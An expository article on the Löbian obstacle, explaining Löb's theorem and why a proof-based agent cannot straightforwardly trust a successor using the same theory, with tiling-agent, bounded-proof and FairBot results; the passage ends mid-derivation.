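# The Assumptions Behind the Löbian Obstacle for Self-Modifying Agents

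## Proof, truth and Löb's theorem

The Löbian obstacle is a problem about trust between artificial agents that reason by proof. It arises when an agent acts only if it can prove that the action achieves its goal, and one of its options is to build another agent of the same kind or rewrite itself into one. In 2013 the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that a simple agent of this sort cannot always trust the agent it would build, even if both use the same axioms, rules of inference and standard for acting.

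The Löbian obstacle arises from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. In a 2008 post introducing *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, Yudkowsky noted in parentheses that being unable to trust a proof system just like one's own "may be an issue for self-modifying AIs". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, later cited the theorem so often that it published an introduction by Patrick LaVictoire to explain why. In short, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the theorem illustrates the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

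### Theories and proofs

A theory is a set of axioms with rules of inference. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and the last line is the theorem. PA has infinitely many axioms, because it has an induction axiom for every formula, but a computer can check whether a given line is an axiom. It can therefore also check whether a given list is a proof.

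A program can therefore list all of PA's theorems. It runs through every finite string of symbols, shortest first, and prints the last line of each string that is a proof. A theory whose theorems a program can list is called recursively enumerable. The program eventually prints every theorem, but no general method can determine whether a sentence it has not yet printed will ever appear. An agent that waits for a proof before it acts likewise has no general way to tell whether a proof exists.

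Let T be any recursively enumerable theory that includes basic arithmetic. T's sentences are about numbers, but they can express claims about proofs through a method Kurt Gödel introduced in 1931, which gives every sentence and every proof a code number. In the scheme used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, the symbol "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 5, so "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. These numbers become the exponents of the first three primes, which gives the code number 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number factors into primes in only one way, so an expression can be recovered from its code number. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and so the expression 0′, the notation for the number one.

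Mechanical questions about strings of symbols now become questions about numbers. The arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) holds when x is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code y. Because proof-checking is mechanical, if a number n codes a proof of a sentence φ, T proves that it does, and if n does not, T proves that it does not. Putting "there is an x such that" in front of Prf(x, y) gives the provability predicate. Applied to the code of φ, it becomes the arithmetical sentence that some number codes a proof of φ, usually abbreviated □φ. This notation is a little misleading, because □φ contains the code number of φ rather than φ itself.

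Löb's theorem requires this predicate to satisfy three conditions, called the derivability conditions. Löb arrived at them by simplifying a list in a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. The notation T ⊢ φ means "T proves φ".

- Necessitation: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. Whenever a proof exists, T also proves that it exists, because the proof has a code number and checking that number is a finite calculation.
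- Distribution: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ, one can join them end to end and add ψ as a last line, and T proves that this always works.
- Internal necessitation: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. T proves the necessitation condition about itself: if a proof of φ exists, then so does a proof that it exists.

Necessitation and distribution are easy to establish for PA. Internal necessitation takes about a dozen pages of tedious work, according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of university lecture notes on logic that explains why all three hold.

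### Truth, consistency and soundness

"T proves φ" means that a certain kind of finite list of strings exists, whereas "φ is true" is a claim about the numbers. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, is true if every even number above two is the sum of two primes, regardless of what any theory proves. A theory with a false axiom proves falsehoods, and even one whose axioms are all true leaves some truths unproved.

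T is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. Let ⊥ stand for some absurdity such as 0 = 1; then the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses T's consistency in T's own language. Soundness is the stronger property that everything T proves is true. No single sentence of arithmetic can express it, because arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, a result usually credited to Alfred Tarski. The next best thing is an infinite collection of sentences, one for each φ:

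□φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ").

This is the soundness schema, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* lists among the "reflection principles". Consistency is one instance, because substituting ⊥ for φ gives □⊥ → ⊥, which is another way of writing ¬□⊥.

A theory can be consistent without being sound. Take PA and add the false sentence "PA is inconsistent" as a new axiom. If PA is consistent, the enlarged theory is consistent too, because PA cannot refute the new axiom (this is Gödel's theorem, below), but it is unsound because that axiom is false. It even proves itself inconsistent, since every proof in PA is also a proof in the enlarged theory. An agent that reasoned from such a theory might wrongly prove that some action would achieve its goal, without ever running into a contradiction. So an agent that relies on another's proofs needs assurance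 that the other's theory is not only consistent but also sound, at least for sentences about what actions bring about.

### Löb's theorem

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory T of this kind does not prove ¬□⊥, the sentence that expresses T's own consistency.

Löb's theorem states that, for any sentence φ, if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. The converse is trivial, since a theory that proves φ also proves every conditional with φ as its consequent. T therefore proves the instance □φ → φ of the soundness schema for exactly those sentences φ that it proves.

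Yudkowsky's cartoon guide illustrates how strange this is with the sentence "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5". By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this harmless-looking sentence only if it also proves 1 + 2 = 5. Because PA refutes 1 + 2 = 5, proving the sentence would amount to proving that PA does *not* prove 1 + 2 = 5. Similarly, anyone who found a proof in PA of "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" could turn it into a proof of the conjecture.

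Löb's theorem came out of a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952, whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, unlike Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own *un*provability. In *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955), Löb showed that T does prove H. If T ⊢ H ↔ □H, then T ⊢ □H → H, so T ⊢ H by the theorem. A footnote credits the general statement of the theorem to the journal's anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin.

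The proof adapts an old paradox about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it asserts holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what the sentence asserts. The sentence is therefore true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". The new sentence is legitimate because arithmetic can express provability, but one step of the argument now needs an additional assumption, an instance of the soundness schema.

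Building the sentence requires Gödel's diagonal lemma, which states that for any formula A(x) about code numbers, there is a sentence D such that T proves D equivalent to "A holds of D's own code". D contains a recipe for computing the code of the whole sentence, recipe included, rather than a literal copy of itself. Applying the lemma to the formula "if the sentence with code x is provable, then φ" gives a sentence L. If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then every line below is a theorem of T.

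1. L ↔ (□L → φ). The diagonal lemma.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)). Necessitation, from the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ). Distribution, from line 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). Distribution again, inside line 3.
5. □L → □□L. Internal necessitation.
6. □L → □φ. From lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ. The assumption.
8. □L → φ. From lines 6 and 7.
9. L. By line 1, L is equivalent to line 8.
10. □L. Necessitation, from line 9.
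11. φ. From lines 8 and 10.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any φ, true or false, and establish only that a proof of L would yield a proof of φ. The assumption is first needed in line 7, where it lets T go from "φ is provable" to φ. T can then prove L, and therefore φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. If T proves its own consistency, ¬□⊥, then it also proves the equivalent statement □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem, T then proves ⊥, so it is inconsistent. Saitou and Noguchi (2026) checked proofs of both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems with the program Lean in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*.

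The argument used no arithmetic beyond the diagonal lemma and the derivability conditions, so it applies to anything else with those properties. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, reads □ as "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" and finds that most standard logics of knowledge and belief have unacceptable consequences once the agent can consider self-referential sentences. The usual logic of knowledge includes the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. This axiom has the same form as the soundness schema, and with Löb's theorem it implies that the agent knows every sentence, including false ones.

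A designer might look for a way out by dropping one of these ingredients, since a theory that lacks one may escape the theorem. The definition of the provability predicate also matters. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised a variant that counts a proof of φ only if no smaller number codes a proof of φ's negation. For a consistent theory, this predicate picks out exactly the same theorems, but T can prove its own consistency when consistency is phrased with it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. That sentence may no longer express what one wanted to know, however.

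### One proof at a time

If someone produces a proof of φ in T, then φ is a theorem of T, and no principle about the reliability of T's proofs is needed. Löb's theorem does not prevent this. T also proves, for every particular number n, the conditional "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". If n does code such a proof, T proves φ outright, and if it does not, T proves that it does not, so the conditional holds trivially. But unless T already proves φ, it does not prove □φ → φ, the single sentence that covers all numbers together.

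T can prove every case and miss the generalization because its axioms hold in more than one model. They hold of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, …, which logicians call the standard model, but also in nonstandard models, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. In a nonstandard model, □φ can be true because an extra element satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of φ", although it corresponds to no finite proof. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* describes such an element as encoding a nonstandard proof with infinitely many steps. T proves only what holds in all its models, and for any φ that T does not prove, there is a model in which □φ is true and φ is false.

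None of this is evidence against T. Mathematicians have good grounds for thinking PA is sound, and a stronger theory can prove PA consistent, the simplest being PA with "PA is consistent" as an extra axiom. This stronger theory does not prove its own consistency, but one can add that as another axiom and repeat the process indefinitely. A theory's proof of its own consistency would not be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

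An agent, however, wants the soundness schema for a different purpose, as a step in its reasoning about what another agent will do. A weaker principle does hold. If T is sound and T ⊢ □φ, then □φ is true, so a proof of φ exists and T ⊢ φ. This helps an agent that has already established that a particular sentence is provable, but an agent deciding whether to build another has not done so. It has to start by supposing that the new agent finds a proof in T that its action achieves the goal, before any such proof exists and often without knowing what the action will be. To conclude from this that the action achieves the goal, it needs □φ → φ for sentences it has not proved, and it cannot have those instances if its own theory is also T.

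## The original design: an agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described their agent in October 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They treated self-modification as a special case of building another agent, in which the successor replaces the original on the same hardware. Because most useful rewrites change very little, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concentrated on successors that closely resemble their parents. If a design approves a copy of itself, that copy can approve another in the same way, and the design repeats like floor tiles, hence the word "tiling".

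LaVictoire's lecture notes, *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, open with an AI called Deep Thought 1.0 that takes only actions it can show to have good consequences. One of these actions is designing Deep Thought 2.0, which is better at deduction. Deep Thought 1.0 cannot work out what its successor will do, because the successor can deduce more than it can. It would seem enough for Deep Thought 1.0 to know that the successor has the same goals, acts only when it deduces that the consequences are good, and makes reliable deductions, but it cannot establish the last of these.

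### Two agents and their action rules

The 2013 model has a parent, A1, and a successor, A0. Both reason in the same theory T, whose axioms also describe their world. The world is deterministic, and its starting state is known. A1 moves first and can either build A0 or do something else. If A1 builds A0, A0 makes the second and last move. The goal is a sentence G in T's language. Every outcome either satisfies G or does not, and all outcomes that satisfy it are equally good.

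Let b stand for one of A0's possible actions, and also for the sentence that A0 performs it. A0 follows this action rule:

A0 performs b only if T ⊢ b → G.

A1's rule tolerates one more outcome, the null outcome ∅ (the symbol ∨ means "or"):

A1 performs a only if T ⊢ a → (G ∨ ∅).

The null outcome, ∅, occurs if A0 never finds a proof and so never acts. A1's rule has to allow this outcome because A1 usually cannot prove that A0's search will succeed. To prove that, A1 would have to show that T contains a proof that some action achieves G, which is most of A0's work. Because ∅ is allowed, A1 has to prove only that A0 will achieve G if it acts. The two rules are one rule because A0 moves last. Once A0 acts, ∅ is no longer possible, so "G or ∅" reduces to G.

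Because of this allowance, a successor that can never do anything also passes A1's test, so something other than the rule has to steer A1 toward useful successors. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a separate component for this, a "suggester" that nobody has to trust. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof, and the agent checks the proof before it acts. A bad suggester can make the agent useless, but as long as everything T proves is true, it cannot make the agent do worse than its default behavior.

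For example, suppose a world contains two registers, each holding 0, and the goal G is that the two numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12. A0 can enter one number in each register. Entering 2 and 6 achieves G, and T proves that it does. Entering 3 and 5 gives the right sum but a product of 15, so T proves that this action fails. If A0 enters nothing, both registers stay at 0, which is the null outcome. A1 could solve this puzzle by itself, but the puzzle represents problems that only the successor can solve.

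### The missing step

A1 can read A0's source code. A0 searches for proofs in T, checks each candidate, and carries out an action b only after it has accepted a proof of b → G. T can express facts about programs just as it can express facts about proofs, so A1 can reason about this code inside T. In formulas, A0 stands for the sentence "A1 builds the successor." A1 would like to give a five-line argument.

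1. T ⊢ A0 → for every b, b → □(b → G). This comes from the code: if A0 performs an action, a proof exists in T that the action achieves G.
2. T ⊢ A0 → (if A0 performs no action, then ∅). This also comes from the code, together with the description of the world.
3. T ⊢ for every b, □(b → G) → (b → G). This is the missing step: if T proves that an action achieves G, then it does.
4. T ⊢ A0 → for every b, b → G. From lines 1 and 3.
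5. T ⊢ A0 → (G ∨ ∅). From lines 2 and 4, since A0 either performs some action or performs none.

Line 5 is what A1's rule requires before A1 may build A0. Lines 1 and 2 cause no difficulty. Line 3 is the soundness schema, restricted to sentences about what A0's actions achieve. A1 cannot prove it for actions that T does not already prove to be good.

A1 therefore learns from the code that a proof will exist, but does not get a proof it could check. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) draws the same distinction, in that permission for one particular action is easier to justify than general permission to delegate actions to a second agent.

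People outside the model can accept line 3 because they believe that T is sound. They conclude that any action A0 proves to be good is good, so they approve of A0. A designer would justify building A1 in the same way. Fallenstein and Soares's aim was that an agent should be able to justify a successor of the same architecture by the argument that justified its own. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) gives the reasoning such an agent would need: "my own reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound as well". The designer can reason this way by relying on a trust in T that is not a theorem of T, but the agent's rule counts only theorems of T.

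### Entering 3 and 5

The register world shows what would go wrong if T did prove line 3. Let b be the action of entering 3 and 5. By arithmetic, T ⊢ b → ¬G, because the product is 15. Now suppose that T also proves the instance of line 3 for this action:

T ⊢ □(b → G) → (b → G).

Like the earlier sentence about 1 + 2 = 5, this looks harmless, but by Löb's theorem it follows that

T ⊢ b → G.

T now proves both that entering 3 and 5 achieves the goal and that it does not. Both statements are conditionals that are true if A0 never enters 3 and 5, so this is not yet a contradiction. Together they let T prove that A0 will never take this action (T ⊢ ¬b).

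This matters because A0 acts on proofs. Its rule permits it to enter 3 and 5 if T proves b → G, which T now does. If A0's search finds this proof before the one for 2 and 6, A0 enters 3 and 5 and misses the goal, so T has proved a falsehood. In a world this simple, T can also follow A0's program step by step and prove that A0 takes the action. T would then prove both b and ¬b, which makes it inconsistent.

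The instance of line 3 for the good action, entering 2 and 6, is harmless because T proves outright that the action achieves G. A1 can therefore trust A0's proofs about exactly those actions that A1 could have proved good without A0. In the version of this result in LaVictoire's notes, the first Deep Thought can affirm that the second is reliable only if both are unreliable.

A designer could still write line 3 into T as a set of axioms. Fallenstein and Soares note that one can construct a theory that contains its own soundness schema, but by Gödel's second theorem such a theory is inconsistent. They also illustrate the problem without formal logic. An agent's goal is that someone presses a button at some time. It can press the button now or wait, and if it waits it will face the same choice again with the same code. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have an argument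 that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. It repeats this reasoning at every later step and never presses the button. An agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot complete this argument, because it cannot trust its later self's conclusions, so it presses the button at once. The obstacle prevents a mistake in this case, and any repair has to avoid reintroducing it.

### Conditional trust

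Line 3 asks for more than A1 seems to need. A1 is interested in A0's proofs only in the case where A0 exists, so perhaps it could make its trust depend on that:

T ⊢ A0 → (□(b → G) → (b → G)).

Löb's theorem does not apply directly, because this sentence does not have the form □φ → φ. But suppose that only A0 can take the action. If b happens, then A1 must have built A0, and T proves this: T ⊢ b → A0. Putting the two together gives

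T ⊢ b → (□(b → G) → (b → G)).

The condition at the front is now redundant, since the sentence at the end already begins with b, and "if b, then if b, then G" is equivalent to "if b, then G". Dropping it leaves the unconditional instance, T ⊢ □(b → G) → (b → G), and Löb's theorem again yields T ⊢ b → G for the action of entering 3 and 5.

The same rearrangement applies to the approval itself. Suppose A1 establishes line 5 by any argument. If only A0 can perform b, then T proves b → (G ∨ ∅). An action by A0 excludes ∅, so T proves b → G. This holds for every action open to A0, including the bad ones. So A1 can approve A0 only if T proves that A0 will take no bad action. But a proof that A0 will not take a bad action b also proves b → G, which permits A0 to take b. The situation is stable only if T can prove in some other way that A0 will do something else, for instance because A1 has worked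 out which proof A0 will find first.

A reader of LaVictoire's notes suggested another condition. Deep Thought 1.0 cannot prove that its successor is reliable, but perhaps it can prove that *if* its own reasoning is reliable, then so is its successor's, and that might be enough in practice. If this means that the agent reasons in a theory that assumes its own consistency, the theory is inconsistent, as LaVictoire answered. If it means that the agent reasons in PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, the theory avoids this problem, but the agent still cannot prove that a successor of the same design is reliable. The successor would also use the enlarged theory, which does not prove its own consistency.

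Agents with a common theory may still be able to rely on one another. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes a sequence of agents that all use PA. Each can continue or quit, and continuing is better unless a later agent "explodes". Each agent goes through possible claims about its payoffs in a fixed order and acts on the first one it can prove. If a later agent might first consider a claim in favor of exploding, an earlier agent cannot trust it. PA cannot prove its own consistency, and if PA were inconsistent, the later agent would prove that claim and explode. The earlier agent therefore quits, although the later one would not in fact explode.

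Suppose instead that PA proves that every agent starts by considering the right claim about continuing. Then a proof that all the agents continue would make each of them continue. PA can verify this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves that they all continue. Here the theorem makes trust possible, but this argument no longer works if the agents must consider some other action first. The 2013 argument rules out the general route, in which a parent approves a successor *because* the successor acts only on proofs.

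### The premises

The five-line argument and its failure depend on six assumptions about the agents. Each enters at a particular line.

1. **One fixed theory, shared by both agents (line 3).** The □ in line 1 refers to proofs in A0's theory, while the ⊢ in front of it refers to proofs in A1's. Löb's theorem applies to line 3 because the two theories are the same.
2. **Action only on proof (lines 1 and 5).** A0's rule is the reason line 1 contains □ at all. A1's rule is the reason that nothing short of a theorem will do in line 5, however good the evidence that T is sound.
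3. **A goal stated as one sentence (lines 1, 3, 4 and 5).** The same G appears throughout, so what A0 proves is word for word what A1 needs. If each agent's goal referred to its own position, such as "within ten steps from now", A1 would have to translate A0's conclusion before using it.
4. **Good-enough success (lines 1 and 5).** A proof that an action achieves G is sufficient. Neither agent has to show that no other action would be better.
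5. **Unforeseen actions (lines 1, 3 and 4).** The words "for every b" are there because A1 does not know which action A0 will take. If it did, it could examine that action by itself.
6. **One rule for all actions (line 5).** A1 holds the building of A0 to the same standard as entering numbers in a register: a proof that the result is G or ∅.

Line 3 can hold if the parent has a stronger theory than the successor. Fallenstein and Soares start from the standard axioms of set theory as T₀ and let each theory Tₙ₊₁ add the soundness schema for Tₙ. An agent using T₇ can then approve one using T₆, but after seven rewrites it is down to T₀. Starting at an infinite level only delays this, because the levels are ordinals (numbers that continue the counting sequence past the finite ones), and every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

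The parent's theory does not have to be stronger in every respect. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in a theory that is neither stronger nor weaker than PA, as a reader of an earlier draft of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* pointed out in the comments on Yudkowsky's announcement of the paper.

The requirement to act only on proofs makes a theory's inability to prove its own soundness a problem for agents. Mathematicians work in such theories without being hindered, but an agent that follows A1 must refuse any action it cannot justify with a proof, so what T cannot prove limits what the agent can do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) also singles out this feature, describing the earlier work as concerned with logical agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion.

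In the abstract of their 2015 report, which MIRI announced, Fallenstein and Soares call it unlikely that real agents would base their behavior entirely on formal proofs, but they describe proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. There is also a practical reason to start from proof. People already use formal logic where they want very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and Soares and Fallenstein argue that an AI system might do something similar before a dangerous self-modification, even if it does most of its thinking in other ways. In the discussion of the announcement, critics asked why this model should resemble the AI systems people would build. The reply was that the model offered a first simple formalism with a precise difficulty in it, not a prediction that "this Godelian difficulty will block AI".

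### Simplifications that make no difference

Other features of the 2013 model shorten the argument but do not contribute to the obstacle. One is the null outcome, ∅. Without it, A1 would have to prove that building A0 leads to G, which is harder than proving that it leads to G or ∅. The number of agents does not matter either, since a grandparent A2 would need line 3 in the same way to approve A1.

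The design also simplifies by allowing A0 to search for proofs forever, which no computer can do. But a version of Löb's theorem exists for searches limited to proofs up to a certain length, and according to LaVictoire, the phenomena that MIRI studied with the theorem behave the same way under a large enough limit.

The largest simplification is that the world is known and deterministic. Fallenstein and Soares dropped this assumption and found the same gap. Their agent makes an observation and then chooses an action. A function gives the expected utility of each action after each observation, which is the average value of the action's results weighted by their probabilities. The agent also has a default action for each observation. It takes a suggested action instead only if it can prove in T that the suggested action has at least as much expected utility as the default.

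Suppose the suggested action is to rewrite the agent into a new version with the same architecture but its own fallback and its own theory T′. Proving that this is acceptable requires facts about the environment and a fact about theories. About the environment, T must prove that the value of the rewrite equals the average value of what the new version goes on to do. The average is taken over the observations the new version might make, and includes a term for the chance that the boundary between the agent and its environment breaks down. T must also prove that the new fallback would do at least as well as the old one. A designer can reasonably hope to make both provable in T.

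The agent must still show that the new version's actions are at least as good as its fallback. The new version departs from its fallback only when it has a proof in T′ that this does no worse, so T must prove that what T′ proves is true. If T′ is T, this is the same requirement as line 3. By Löb's theorem, T can prove it only if T already proves that *every* action, after every observation, is at least as good as the new fallback. That would make the fallback the worst of all possible policies. The same absurdity arose in the register world, where trust in A0's proofs certified 3 and 5 along with 2 and 6. Probabilities about the environment did not help, because the agent's uncertainty was about T.

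Their version also keeps the premise of good-enough success. The agent compares each suggestion with a fallback, but it can still accept any suggestion that reaches a threshold.

### Three principles

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff traced the obstacle to the combination of Löb's theorem with three requirements that each look reasonable alone: the tiling, naturalistic and Vingean principles. *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* restates these principles for an agent that faces a series of hard mathematical questions and must, in each round, answer one and design the agent for the next round. The solution should reproduce itself from round to round (tiling) and treat answering and designing uniformly (naturalistic). The first agent does not have time to answer all the questions in advance (Vingean).

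The tiling principle requires a design to approve successors of the same design, which is why the parent and its successor share a theory and an action rule. A parent with a stronger theory than its successor avoids the difficulty in line 3, but then even the smallest improvement to the program forces a change in the mathematics the agent accepts. In the discussion of the announcement, a main reason given for wanting tiling was that a small change to the program should need only a small amount of new checking and should not force the agent to alter its mathematics or its goals.

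The naturalistic principle treats an agent as part of the world it acts on, so the same rule governs changes to the agent and to anything else. A separate rule for internal changes would make the Löbian obstacle much easier to avoid, but it would be hard to enforce. An agent forbidden to modify its own code might build an external device that does so, and a newly attached processor starts outside the agent and ends up inside it.

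Under the naturalistic principle, the obstacle also affects agents that never rewrite themselves. Fallenstein and Soares treat staying the same as a choice of successor, because an agent that leaves its code alone still determines which program will act next. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* gave the example of an agent that can destroy itself in exchange for ten dollars. To see that this is a bad trade, the agent has to expect its future decisions to be worth more than ten dollars, and those decisions will be based on proofs in its own theory.

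The Vingean principle requires the parent to reason about its successor's actions only in general terms. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict the behavior of beings smarter than they are. A1 may verify that A0's code never triggers an action without a valid proof, since this applies to all of A0's actions at once, but it may not run A0 to see what it does. Ordinarily, an agent plans around another agent's moves by backward induction, working out what the other would do in each situation and choosing accordingly. Soares and Fallenstein reject this as a model of self-improvement because a successor whose actions the parent could all calculate would not be any smarter than the parent.

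## A successor whose reasoning can be checked in advance

Suppose that A1 disregards the Vingean principle and works out what A0 will do. In the register world, A1 can easily do this by running A0's proof search until it reaches the first proof that A0 would accept. That proof shows that entering 2 and 6 achieves the goal. The rest of the 2013 design stays the same, including the shared theory T and the rule of acting only on proofs.

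Let b be the action of entering 2 and 6. A1's argument for building A0 now has three lines.

1. T ⊢ A0 → b. A1 has followed A0's program to the end, and T can reproduce that calculation.
2. T ⊢ b → G. This is the last line of the proof that A0 will find.
3. T ⊢ A0 → G. From lines 1 and 2.

Here A1 already has a proof of b → G in its own theory, so it can reproduce it. A1 does not need the soundness schema, so Löb's theorem does not apply. The conclusion is stronger than A1's rule requires because it excludes the null outcome.

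However, A1 has checked only one action and has not come to trust A0's reasoning. It could approve a successor with an unsound theory in the same way if it knew the successor would enter 2 and 6.

### Deep Blue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the drawback using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well by making those moves. Its programmers could not play at that level, so they had to run it without knowing what moves it would make. They also didn't know how Kasparov would reply. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, they relied on "a well-justified but abstract belief" that Deep Blue was trying to win and reasoning effectively to that end, which they based on how it searched through possible continuations of the game.

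Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* raises the objection that someone could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by doing all of its computations by hand. This is true, but that person would be running Deep Blue on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, so a person examining one position per second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work.

A parent with full foresight is in the same situation. Once A1 has the proof about 2 and 6, it could enter the numbers itself. A0 might still be useful because it can reach the registers and A1 cannot, but it does no reasoning that A1 has not already done.

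In the theory of tiling agents, this becomes a rule about formulas. A successor's sensor readings, internal states and actions may appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every b". The rule allows the sentence "for every b, if A0 performs b, then b achieves G" but not "A0 enters 2 and 6", because the second names a specific action.

### Ten sensors

Foresight takes less computation in the 2013 world than it can elsewhere, because that world is deterministic and A1 knows its starting state. Suppose instead that A0 will read ten yes/no sensors before it acts, and that A1 does not know what they will show. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of readings, so A1 has to run A0's search 1,024 times, although A0 will run it only once.

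Each additional sensor doubles the work. If A0 reads the ten sensors twice, and its second action can depend on both readings, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories. Thirty rounds of readings give 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A parent that had worked through all 1,024 cases could write the answers in a table and build a successor that only looked up the right row. It could save effort by grouping readings that lead to the same action, but only if it could prove this about a whole group without running each case. (A tiling theorem that Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved in 2025, for agents that maximize expected utility, relies on something close to foresight.)

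### Proofs up to a fixed length

A1 can also know something about A0's reasoning without knowing its result. Suppose that A0 may use only proofs of at most N characters, and write □ₙφ, with the limit as a subscript, for "T has a proof of φ of at most n characters". With N as the limit, the missing step of the 2013 argument becomes

T ⊢ for every b, □<sub>N</sub>(b → G) → (b → G).

T can prove this for any particular N, because only finitely many strings are short enough to matter and a proof in T can cover each of them. But checking every string would take as much work as running A0's search. Even with a two-symbol alphabet, there are about 2¹⁰⁰¹ strings of up to 1,000 characters.

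A much shorter argument exists. A proof of at most N characters contains only sentences of limited complexity, and T can define truth for those, although it cannot define truth for all of its own sentences. T can then show that the axioms among them are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth, so every line of such a proof is true, including the conclusion. This argument covers all the short proofs at once, so A1 does not have to find out which one A0 will use.

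The logician Pavel Pudlák and others have studied how long such arguments must be. Their results mostly concern the sentence Con(n), which states that no proof in T of length n or less ends in a contradiction. Con(n) is weaker than soundness, but it is still very useful when a finite calculation can show that an action fails. For example, a short proof that entering 3 and 5 achieves G could be combined with the calculation that 3 × 5 = 15, which shows that they don't. The result would be a proof of a contradiction not much longer than the two together.

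*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews the known bounds. In 1979, Harvey Friedman showed that the shortest proof of Con(n) in T has length at least n^ε for some ε > 0, and asked whether polynomial length is enough. Pudlák showed that it is for many theories, including PA and the standard axioms of set theory. The bounds are closer together in proof systems with a rule for naming an object once a proof has shown that it exists. In these systems, the proof must have length at least about n/log² n, and for some theories a length proportional to n is enough.

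The lower bound comes from a finite version of Gödel's argument, which uses a sentence stating that it has no proof in T of length n or less. If the sentence had such a proof, T would have proved a false sentence. So the sentence is true, and any proof of it is longer than n. T can derive it from Con(n) in relatively few steps, so a very short proof of Con(n) would give a proof of the sentence of length n or less, which is impossible.

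The upper bound helps A1. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, a 2020 paper, states that a program can write out these proofs of Con(n) in polynomial time, so A1 would not have to search for them. But A0's search may have to go through a number of strings that grows exponentially with N. A1 can therefore vouch for far more reasoning than it could carry out. A1 obeys the quantifier rule, and A0 can still discover things that A1 does not know.

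### When Löb's theorem applies again

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that a form of Löb's theorem still holds when proofs are limited in length, even though the theorem depends on proofs about proofs and each layer takes up space. The paper's example is FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate.

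When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large enough, even though it seems that each would wait for the other until both searches ran out and both defected. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none gave the right answer with a valid argument.

The theorem behind this result concerns a family of sentences p(k), one for each number k. In the register world, p(k) could be the claim that entering 3 and 5 achieves G when A0's limit is k characters. Suppose that T has a *single* proof of

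for every k, □ₖp(k) → p(k).

Then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The derivation follows Löb's but also tracks the lengths of proofs. It uses a second limit g, which also depends on k. For large k, g is much smaller than k but much larger than the number of digits in k.

1. L(k) ↔ (□<sub>g</sub>L(k) → p(k)). A version of the diagonal lemma supplies such a sentence for every k.
2. □<sub>g</sub>L(k) → □ₖp(k). This takes the same steps as in Löb's proof. Each step adds characters, but g is small enough that the total stays below k.
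3. □<sub>g</sub>L(k) → p(k). From line 2 and the assumption.
4. L(k). By line 1, L(k) is equivalent to line 3.
5. □<sub>g</sub>L(k). Lines 1 to 4 form one proof that covers all large k. To obtain the case for a particular k, one only has to add a line with that number written out, so the whole proof fits within g.
6. p(k). From lines 3 and 5.

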